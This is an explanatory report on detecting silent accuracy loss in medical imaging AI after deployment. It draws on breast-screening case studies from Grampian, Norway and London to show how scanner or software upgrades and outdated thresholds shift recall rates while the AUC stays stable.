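# Detecting silent performance degradation in AI deployed across a whole health system

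## What silent degradation is and what a monitor can measure

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates from a medical image or a patient's record whether the patient has a particular disease. Screening programmes use it to pick out mammograms (breast X-rays) that may show cancer, and emergency departments use it to move scans showing a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of a radiologist's list. Before a regulator authorises the software, the manufacturer tests it on images from certain hospitals and scanners, but it then runs for years on images from others. Silent degradation is a fall in the accuracy or usefulness of such a system that produces no visible fault. The software still returns a result for every patient, and wrong results look the same as correct ones.

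The problem is worse when one system serves a whole population. A loss of accuracy too small for any single clinic to notice can still harm many people, and once every site uses the same software, there may be no site without it to compare against.

### From image to decision

Most imaging AI is a neural network, a program with internal numbers that developers adjust until its output on a large set of past images matches the known diagnoses. For each new image, it computes a score, say between 0 and 100, that tends to be higher when disease is present. Someone, usually the manufacturer or the hospital, picks a threshold, and the AI flags every case that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the AI catches more disease but also flags more healthy people.

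Several common measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the AI flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened whom the programme flags or calls back for further tests. It is the easiest of these to measure because counting recalls doesn't require a diagnosis.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the AI scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing products but risky as the only thing to monitor. If new image-processing software lowered every score by ten points, the AUC would not change, but at the old threshold the AI would flag fewer of the people who have the disease.

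Some models output a risk instead of a bare score. These models also need to be well calibrated, meaning that the risks they output match the frequencies doctors later observe. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 0.8, about 80% turn out to have the condition. A model's calibration can worsen while its ranking of patients stays stable. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which this happened.

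### Why nobody notices

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 8 in every 1,000 of whom have breast cancer, and for simplicity that the AI alone decides whom to recall. The AI's sensitivity then falls from 90% to 80%, while its specificity stays at 95%.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 720 | 640 |
| Cancers missed | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy women recalled | 4,960 | 4,960 |
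| All women recalled | 5,680 | 5,600 |
| Recall rate | 5.68% | 5.60% |

The number of missed cancers doubles, so 80 more women are wrongly told they don't have cancer, but the recall rate falls by only 0.08 percentage points. The number of women recalled varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 73, so a drop of 80 is hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation.

The number of cancers found is more informative, since it falls from 7.2 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But it would fall by the same amount with an AI that had not degraded if 7.1 women per 1,000 had cancer that year instead of 8. To distinguish degradation from a drop in cancer rates, the programme has to find the cancers that the AI missed. Doctors diagnose these either between screening rounds after a negative screen, as interval cancers, or at the next round, which in many programmes is two or three years away. The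 wait between the AI's output and the diagnosis that shows whether it was right is called the label delay ("label" is the machine-learning term for the correct answer). Where radiologists read the same images, they would catch some of the eighty, and their disagreements with the AI would provide an earlier sign of degradation.

### What changes

Drift is a change over time in the images, the patients, or the link between images and disease. It may harm performance in different ways, or not at all.

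In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) attribute drift in radiology AI most often to subtle changes in the input, such as those caused by a new scanning protocol, different image processing, or a replacement machine. These changes shift the network's scores, though a radiologist may barely notice them.

Patients change as well. A clinic may begin to serve younger people than those in the training data, which statisticians call covariate shift. In label shift, the disease becomes more common but each case looks the same as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the model is no longer well calibrated. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In a hospital where 20% have it, the model's risk estimates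 may be too low.

The link between image and disease can also change, which is called concept shift. This happens when the disease takes new forms or doctors define it differently. New clinical guidelines can give the same patient a different diagnosis, so a model that follows the old rule becomes wrong even though its inputs haven't changed. One event can cause several of these changes at once. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. It relied on breathing rate and how patients arrived, COVID-19 altered both, and the model's accuracy dropped.

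Finally, the AI may change while everything around it stays the same. When a manufacturer releases a new version, the same image may get a different score. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the regulator and then make the planned changes without a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Since October 2024, British hospitals have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which the Royal College of Radiologists wrote for its members.

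A fall in measured accuracy is not enough to identify its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. A bad update may call for restoring the old version, a shift in scores may call for a new threshold, and a change in the disease may call for retraining the model.

### The claim that over 90% of models degrade

Writers often put a number on how common degradation is. Flanders and colleagues, for instance, write that "over 90% of AI models can experience temporal performance degradation", a figure that comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022).

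Vela and colleagues tested four standard types of model (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets, for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset. They simulated thousands of deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured the model's error on data from a later date. They divided the later error by the error at training. This ratio stays near 1 if the error is stable and reaches 2 if the mean squared error doubles. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

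The paper paired four methods with 32 datasets, and the resulting 128 combinations are not a sample of the AI models in use anywhere. Four of the datasets came from healthcare, and these concerned how long outpatients would wait for an examination. Of the rest, fifteen concerned flight delays at American airports, eleven the closing prices of shares, and two the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. None of the models read an image or made a diagnosis. The paper also does not state how far the error had to rise before a pair counted as degraded.

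So the study does not support the claim for medical imaging. The rate may be lower there, though this is also a guess. The look of a tumour on a mammogram presumably changes less from one year to the next than the forces behind a share price, unless the hospital replaces its scanner.

The warning about method from Vela and colleagues still applies. They deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, yet some models failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, the neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while the linear regression stayed accurate for several years. Someone monitoring only the data would have had no reason to trust one model more than the other.

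The medical studies that Guan and colleagues review are more relevant, but the long-running ones mostly concern models that use patient records. In one of these, on 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, models that predicted death in hospital remained effective for over a year and then declined gradually. None of this evidence shows how fast imaging AI degrades.

### How many devices there are, and who checks them

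The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list held about 1,450 devices in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total above 1,600 by September. About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology (1,104 of 1,451), according to figures collected by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. A listed device may be sold, but its listing is little evidence of how many hospitals use it or how well it works for their patients. Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on 1,357 authorised devices and found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

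The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a mid-2022 survey of 491 respondents at US hospitals, 44% of whom were using imaging AI clinically. Among hospitals with FDA-cleared imaging tools, 31% monitored them at set intervals against a protocol or predefined measures, 34% monitored them periodically or as issues arose, and 23% did not monitor them. The 34% group is worrying because silent degradation, by definition, raises no issue that would prompt a check.

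A later government survey has more encouraging results, but they don't cover imaging AI specifically. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after installation, and 58% did it for all or most of their models. These models were built into the electronic health record and included tools for billing and scheduling. A hospital's "yes" to the survey also doesn't show whether its checks could have caught the eighty missed cancers.

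Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have had few methods to copy. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) covers literature up to November 2023 and identifies 39 sources that described a monitoring method in usable detail. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic. The United States is still developing its framework. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI announced in November 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. It was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable.

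### What a monitor can look for

Drift is the best-known target, and in principle the most accessible, because it tends to affect many patients in the same direction.

Subgroup failure is a loss of accuracy confined to one group of patients, such as women with dense breasts or the users of one clinic's old scanner, and it may barely change the overall average. Suppose 5% of the women in the example belong to such a group, cancer is as common among them as among the rest, and sensitivity for them drops from 90% to 50%. The AI now finds 20 of their 40 cancers instead of 36, but sensitivity across the whole programme falls only from 90% to 88%. The failure may also have been present since the first day of use, leaving no change over time to detect.

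AI can also lead clinicians into errors, chiefly through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when it is wrong. The software may perform exactly as it did at approval while the radiologist and the AI together do worse than the radiologist did alone. In the remarks that Health Data Management covered, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, made the related point that a hospital can require a clinician to look at every image but cannot learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch the errors that matter.

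A monitor can use seven kinds of data. Three are confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results and interval cancers; an audit sample, which is a random selection of routine cases that experts read again; and surrogate labels, such as the radiologist's report, which stand in for the confirmed diagnosis. A monitor can also track the AI's inputs (the images and who the patients are), its outputs (the scores and the share of cases flagged), and clinicians' behaviour, including how often they overrule the AI. The seventh kind is incident reports from staff who noticed something wrong.

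The signals a monitor can measure differ greatly in what they prove about an AI's performance. Confirmed outcomes measure accuracy directly, but they arrive late, and an alert can lead to treatment that changes them. Inputs and outputs are available the same day, but Andersen and colleagues describe their relation to actual performance as highly unpredictable. For example, the images may change without making the AI less accurate. The radiologist's report can be obtained quickly and cheaply, but it is not an independent check if the radiologist has already seen the AI's answer.

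Four questions therefore apply to every monitoring design in the cases that follow. What does it measure? How long does it take to reveal a real fall in performance? How many false alarms does it raise in the meantime? Which failures can it not detect? As Feng and colleagues explain, performance varies somewhat even when nothing is wrong, so an alarm that goes off at small deviations will often be false, and one that waits for large deviations will be late. Control charts, which plot a measure over time with limits for ordinary variation, let a hospital choose in advance how to balance speed against false alarms. Adjusting those limits cannot reveal failures that don't affect the measure. A nightly check on the brightness of incoming images may catch a new scanner within a day, but however long it runs, it will not show that radiologists have begun to accept wrong suggestions.

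## Two software upgrades in breast screening: Grampian and Norway

Two studies of mammography AI examine separately two changes that usually happen together. In Grampian, a region of north-east Scotland, the X-ray machines received new software while the AI stayed the same. In Norway, researchers compared two versions of an AI on images from a single model of X-ray machine. In both studies, researchers ran the AI retrospectively on stored mammograms, so its output did not affect any woman's care. The studies measure how an upgrade can change an AI's results, but neither tested a monitoring system in live use.

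### New software on the X-ray machines

The British programme invites women aged about 50 to 70 every three years. Two readers examine each mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen and the local health service worked with the London company Kheiron to run its commercial AI program, Mia, on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. They published the results in 2023. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Kheiron supplied the scores and the thresholds, but only the academic team could link the scores to the cancer records.

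At Kheiron's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, and the problem was the threshold. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of X-ray machine, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model that all five Grampian units used.

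The researchers gave Kheiron a separate selection of 16,204 local examinations, only partly drawn from the 55,916, to set a local threshold. The selection included the examinations of 200 women with confirmed cancer. Kheiron chose a threshold of 0.2938. The researchers then plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each X-ray unit and found that it had jumped on four of them, at different dates. They found the explanation in the image headers, the data fields in every digital mammogram that record such things as which machine took the picture and which software it was running. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth unit, a mobile one, kept the old version throughout.

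Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% on version 1.8. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. The wider range is probably due to chance, since some of the later months had only 200 or 300 women. The first reader's sensitivity and specificity also hardly changed.

A jump of this size can be detected without waiting for cancer diagnoses. Even in the post-upgrade month with the smallest increase, Mia would have recalled 79 of 332 women, compared with the 28 to 44 implied by earlier rates. A cumulative sum chart, which *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies to imaging AI, would probably have signalled the change within weeks.

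To fix the problem, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, using 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The team tested these thresholds on the 45,444 examinations, out of the original 55,916, that Kheiron had not used for calibration. Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that routine screening had found, while the first human reader recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women who later had an interval cancer, which the routine readings had missed. But its recall rate was still well above the British standard, which calls for a rate below 9% after double reading.

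Unlike detecting the jump, correcting it required confirmed cancers. So few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade that the team had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases from one of the units to stabilise the new threshold. Grampian screened about 18,600 women a year and found about 8 cancers per 1,000, so collecting another 200 cancers would take about 16 months. A service could therefore notice the jump within weeks but wait more than a year for enough data to correct it properly. Meanwhile, it could raise the threshold until the AI recalled the same share of women as before. This requires no diagnoses, but it assumes that the upgrade shifted everyone's scores without changing their order.

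### Human readers as a comparison series

An AI's recall rate can rise even when the AI is working properly. A clinic may have invited older women that month, or women long overdue for screening, and more of them may have cancer. Human readers would then recall more women too. In Grampian, the first reader's recall rate stayed steady, which made this explanation unlikely. The staggered upgrade dates made it even less likely, because a change in the population was unlikely to reach each X-ray unit in the week of its own upgrade.

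A useful monitor plots the AI's recall rate alongside the readers' and tracks the gap between them. In a programme with double reading, collecting the readers' rate takes almost no extra work because they already record their decisions.

The comparison works only while the readers are independent of the AI. None of the Grampian readers had seen Mia's results. The researchers also compared Mia with the first reader only, because a second reader in the British programme can look up the first reader's opinion. Once a service shows every reader the AI's answer, a faulty AI may shift the readers' recall rate in the same direction as its own, and the gap between the two rates will understate the fault. A service could avoid this by having the first reader decide before seeing the AI's answer.

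Human readers are not a fixed standard either. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 mammograms from one American health system and found that how a mammogram is taken affects both AI and radiologists, sometimes differently. Higher X-ray exposure was associated with lower specificity for a combined AI model but not for the radiologists, while stronger breast compression was associated with lower specificity only for the radiologists. A service that sees a widening gap between the two can therefore infer that something in the imaging has changed, but it still has to find out whose performance has suffered.

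### If the scores had fallen

The Grampian upgrade raised Mia's scores. In a live service where the AI's flags led directly to recalls, staff would have noticed the problem quickly, because assessment clinics would have filled with healthy women. If an upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the service would have recalled fewer women, and some of those the AI no longer flagged would have had cancer. Staff would have had less reason to suspect a problem, because the clinics would have been less busy.

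The two Grampian thresholds suggest how this could happen. Suppose a service sets its threshold at 0.4319, the right value for machines on version 1.8, and then adds a mobile unit that still runs version 1.7. The unit's images produce lower scores, so women with cancer who score between 0.27 and 0.43 fall below the threshold. The study does not report how many cancers were in that range. The AI's recall rate on that unit also drops towards the human readers' 5%, which a manager might well take for an improvement. A monitor for recall rates should therefore have a lower limit as well as an upper one, and staff should investigate a fall as promptly as a rise.

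### Mia in live use

Much the same team later used Mia in routine screening of 10,889 women in Grampian between February and October 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Human readers examined every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output. Senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 examinations that Mia had flagged and the routine process had not. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers.

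Because of the earlier finding, the service postponed all hardware and software changes to its X-ray machines until the study was over. That was feasible for seven months, but a permanent programme cannot refuse upgrades for years.

Even with the machines' software frozen, Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. de Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation, or a change in the machines' software before the study began, caused the difference. The machines had reached version 1.10 by then. Kheiron had advised recalibrating before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points. But Mia had also moved from version 2.0.1 to version 3, and the pandemic had lengthened the gap between some women's screens. We can't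 tell from the recall rates which of these changes mattered.

In the live study, images from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached Mia because an old coding error ended the mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. The women affected had nearly the same rates of recall and cancer detection as the others, so the loss probably did not bias the results. But the AI's recall rate counts only the women whose images arrive, so it can look normal while more than a quarter are missing. Comparing the number of women screened each day with the number of examinations scored would reveal this at once.

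Hospitals may also lack the data that explained the original problem. Mia normally returns a yes or no for each woman. According to the evaluation plan published with *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the underlying score "is not a standard output" of the product, and the team arranged a separate export of the scores and the machine details from the image headers. A hospital that receives only yes or no can chart the recall rate, but it can't see scores gradually approaching the threshold or work out where to set a new one.

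### A new version of the AI

In Norway, the AI changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 117,709 examinations. The examinations took place at two breast centres between 2009 and 2018, all on one model of Siemens machine. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk and goes to roughly a tenth of women. Because both versions scored the same images, any difference in the results must come from the software.

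Version 2.1 performed better than version 1.7 by most measures. Its AUC was 0.976 for screen-detected cancers, up from 0.949, and 0.928 when interval cancers were included, up from 0.908. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the 737 screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%.

The drawbacks are less obvious. The share of all examinations with a score of 10 rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. About 250,000 women attend Norwegian screening each year, so if the same shift held everywhere, some 1,400 more women a year would be placed in the high-risk group. Larsen and colleagues also looked at the 3,071 examinations after which radiologists had recalled a woman who turned out not to have cancer. Version 1.7 had given 25.2% of these false positives the top score, and version 2.1 gave it to 31.4%. The new version's scores would therefore have supported the radiologists' mistaken suspicions more often. The increase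 does not mean that the new version would have caused more false alarms, because the radiologists had made these recalls without the AI.

This affects how to read the improvement in screen-detected cancers, which are by definition cancers that radiologists noticed. An update that simply made the AI's judgements more like a radiologist's would raise the scores of both the cancers that radiologists find and the harmless shadows that worry them. Both sets of scores did rise, but the study can't settle whether this was the reason. Interval cancers are a better test of whether the AI adds something, because radiologists either missed them or had nothing to see. The new version did no better on these, giving the top score to 89 of 200, compared with 90 for the old version.

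### The same total, different women

The near-identical totals for interval cancers conceal a good deal of movement.

| Top score of 10 from | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Version 1.7 only | 11 | 24 |
| Version 2.1 only | 58 | 23 |
| Neither version | 37 | 87 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

Among the interval cancers, 23 (11.5%) moved up to the top score and 24 (12.0%) moved down from it. Almost a quarter of these women moved into or out of the top score, but the changes nearly cancelled out and the total fell by one. Someone who saw only the percentage with the top score under each version, 45.0% and 44.5%, would conclude that the update had made no difference to this group.

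Some of the change in scores is probably noise. About one examination in ten gets the top score, so around 20 of the 200 interval cancers would have received it even if Transpara's scores were unrelated to cancer. Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the program had marked the right spot, so an unknown number of the 24 lost cases were never real detections. Still, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal in 20 of the 24. If the old version had marked the right spot in any of those 20, the upgrade removed a correct warning about a cancer that neither radiologist had flagged.

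Exchange also matters when the cancers gained are of a different kind from those lost. Among the invasive screen-detected cancers that moved up, half of those with a recorded grade were grade 1, the least aggressive. Six of the ten that moved down were grade 3, the most aggressive. Ten cases are far too few to show a tendency, but a hospital would want to know whether the pattern held in a larger sample. To check, it could run both versions on the same recent images before the switch and have a radiologist review every case where they disagree.

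The comparison also came late. The FDA (2024) received the application for version 2.1 in June 2024 and cleared it that November. The Norwegian results appeared in January 2026, more than a year after hospitals could first use version 2.1. The large Swedish MASAI trial, which found 29% more cancers at screening with AI support, used version 1.7. Its results may well carry over to version 2.1, but nobody has repeated the trial with that version.

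### Fixed test sets

A faster way to check a new version is to run it on a fixed set of mammograms with known diagnoses. Britain has such sets because its screening programme uses them to test its human readers, in a scheme called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists pick 60 difficult cases for each set, with an unusually high share of cancers, from images contributed by screening centres across the country. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports that in 2023 researchers led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham suggested regularly assessing AI in the same way.

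A 2025 British study applied the idea to a software update. It ran two successive versions of Lunit Insight MMG, another commercial mammography AI, on ten PERFORMS sets (600 cases) and compared them with more than 1,200 human readers who had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version, 88.2% for the new and 79.0% on average for the humans. Sensitivity was 88.7% for the new version and 83.2% for the humans. Readers who know a test contains many cancers tend to recall more women than they would at work, so the humans' measured specificity is probably lower than it would be in practice.

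The design works well for its purpose. There is no label delay because pathologists have already confirmed the cases, and the hospital can run the test before using the new version on any patient. A serious fault in an update should show up the same day, which is presumably why testers in Moscow repeat such tests after updates. Small faults are harder to find. If a set of 60 cases contained 20 cancers, each missed cancer would lower sensitivity by five percentage points. Even with 600 cases, finding no significant difference does not rule out a modest decline.

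A fixed test set can't detect what happened in Grampian, because its mammograms were taken years earlier on other machines and upgrading a local X-ray machine does not alter them. If the Grampian service had tested Mia on the same 60 cases every month, it would have got identical scores before and after the upgrade, because neither Mia nor the test images had changed. The set is also enriched with hard cases and cancers, while most women who attend routine screening have no cancer and an unremarkable mammogram. It therefore gives little idea of how many of those women the AI would recall, and they are the group in which the Grampian upgrade worsened Mia's performance.

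de Vries and colleagues suggest that services consider realistic breast phantoms, artificial breasts that staff can X-ray on the local machine. Like a fixed set of images, a phantom stays the same, so if staff X-rayed it before and after an upgrade and the AI's score changed, the machine would be the likely cause. But a few phantoms can't represent the variety of real breasts, so a stable score on them would not guarantee stable scores on patients.

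### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make agreed changes to an AI device without a new application. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019 and Congress authorised them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

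Few devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 had one, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). EU medical device law does not yet include such plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to introduce them.

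The manufacturer of Fibresolve, an AI for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, has already used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on test cases kept separate from the training data. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was no worse than the old version within subgroups of patients. This check is stricter than comparing overall averages, but it could still miss an exchange like the Norwegian one if the gains and losses balanced within each subgroup.

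A plan of this kind covers how to make a change safely, but it is much less clear who has to notice that a change is needed. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with plans and reports that the summaries included neither continuous performance monitoring nor predefined levels of drift that would trigger retraining. That is slightly too sweeping, since the summary for MammoScreen BD, a mammography product, mentions monitoring at clinical sites and alerts. The full plans are confidential and may also contain more. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends that the public version cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about an update. Monitoring triggers are not on that list, so their absence from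 the summaries is unsurprising, but a hospital has only the summary and the manufacturer's instructions to rely on.

In May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared BAC, a DeepHealth program that looks for calcium deposits in the arteries of the breast. Its plan allows support for additional X-ray systems and updates to the AI, including updates to "address performance drifts over time". Any modified version must pass the original tests first, and the instructions will describe what has changed for users. The clearance summary does not name a measure of drift, a limit for it, or anyone responsible for checking.

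Such a plan also applies only to changes that the AI's manufacturer makes. In Grampian the AI stayed the same, and the upgrade was to another company's X-ray machines. The BAC summary identifies the additional X-ray systems it may cover by make and model, but not by software version. The make and model of Grampian's machines didn't change, so such a list would not have prompted anyone to retest Mia.

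## A threshold set on old data: Google's mammography AI in London

In Grampian and Norway, researchers ran AI on stored mammograms. A project in London also connected an AI to working screening clinics, where it scored new mammograms within minutes of the X-ray. After about two weeks, the AI had flagged more than twice as many women as the human readers had. The team had used images from 2016 to set the AI's threshold for flagging.

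Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They worked at Google, which developed the AI, and at British universities and National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Before connecting the AI to the clinics, they tested it on old images, and the results included an early sign of the later problem.

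### The test on old images

The retrospective test covered 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 whom five English services had screened, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The team followed them for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. By then 2,001 of the women had been diagnosed with cancer: 876 at the original screen, 336 between screens (interval cancers) and 789 at the next screen.

| | AI | First human reader |
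|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look low because the 2,001 include cancers that were found up to three years later. Some of these were probably too small to see on the original images, or not there yet. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found at the time and 25.0% of the interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of the flagged interval cancers and the tumour itself in 58%.

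The study mainly tested whether the AI's sensitivity and specificity were each at most five percentage points below the first reader's, and the AI passed on both. Five points is a generous margin for specificity. The first reader wrongly recalled 4.8% of healthy women, so an AI that wrongly recalled 9.5% would also have passed.

The AI recalled 6.5% of women overall, but its recall rate differed between two models of X-ray machine from the same manufacturer, Hologic. It recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 11.8%), a gap that chance does not explain. The newer model had taken only 4% of the images, so its higher rate hardly affected the average.

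Kelly and colleagues found no consistent sign that the AI did worse than the first reader in any group by age, ethnicity, breast density or neighbourhood deprivation, but this is weak reassurance for the small groups. In the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, the AI's sensitivity was 7.0 points higher than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 16.0 points lower to no difference. That group had 21 cancers, so one woman accounts for the whole difference.

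The team estimates that a margin of error of five points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of examinations looks too low, because at the study's own rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

### Running the AI silently

In a silent deployment, the AI runs in the clinic on patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees its output. The London deployment was read-only, according to its entry in the ISRCTN clinical study registry, *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022). A relay computer monitored the screening service's records for new clinic lists, fetched the mammograms, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent the images to Google's cloud. The median time from X-ray to AI result was 17.7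 minutes, compared with about two days to the first human reading.

The AI ran at 12 sites belonging to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. The analysis included 9,266 of the 10,878 examinations. Some were excluded because the AI was not designed for them, such as examinations of women with breast implants or those with extra or missing views. The routine process found cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women.

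Because the readers never saw the AI's answers, their recall rate remained an independent comparison, and a badly set threshold did not send anyone to an unnecessary appointment. However, a silent deployment can't show how radiologists will react to the AI, and it normally ends when the AI goes into use. A programme that already uses AI could still run a new version or a new threshold silently beside the current one.

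There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which identified 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Most trials reported the AUC and similar technical measures, but far fewer checked the AI's output against diagnoses made in the clinic.

The AUC is sometimes the right thing to watch. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. The kidney model had lost its ability to rank patients, whereas the London AI still ranked them well.

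### After two weeks

Google set a threshold for each service from that service's own past images, rather than using a single factory threshold like the one first tried in Grampian. The threshold was therefore specific to the service, but it was out of date. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Google used 10,000 cases from each centre to set the threshold and said it would do the same before any clinical use.

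Because few diagnoses were available after two weeks, the team used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. It wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. It also wanted to keep arbitration, the extra review that settles disagreements between readers, below 2.5 times its usual level. The AI's recall rate was far above the two-point limit at both services, so the team raised the thresholds.

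| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

With the new threshold, the AI narrowly met the two-point target at service 1, but at service 2 its recall rate was still 5.3 percentage points higher than the first reader's. Kelly and colleagues note that more of the women in the second period had cancer, but cancer is far too rare for that to raise a recall rate by several points.

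The team attributed the original problem to an eight-year lag between the data used to set the threshold and the live test. In that time the newer Hologic machine had come into use, and the human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2. The machine may account for most of the rise, since the recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% are close to the AI's 10.9% on the same model in the retrospective test. If so, the team could have predicted much of the problem by breaking down the old recall rate by machine and checking which machines the clinics now used.

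The weekly figures varied a great deal for both the AI and the readers, and Kelly and colleagues say this makes drift hard to detect in a population with so little cancer. Chance alone would produce much of the variation in cancers found. The two services together found about nine a week, and at that average the weekly count will usually fall between 4 and 15. Recall rates are much steadier. In a service that screens 500 women a week and recalls 11% of them, the rate will move by about 1.4 points from week to week, so a rate seven points above the first reader's stands out almost immediately.

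### Why the AUC missed it

Kelly and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each breast, counting only cancers found at screening. It was 0.98 both on the old images and in the live deployment. A monitor that tracked only the AUC would have shown no problem while the AI was recalling 12% of women.

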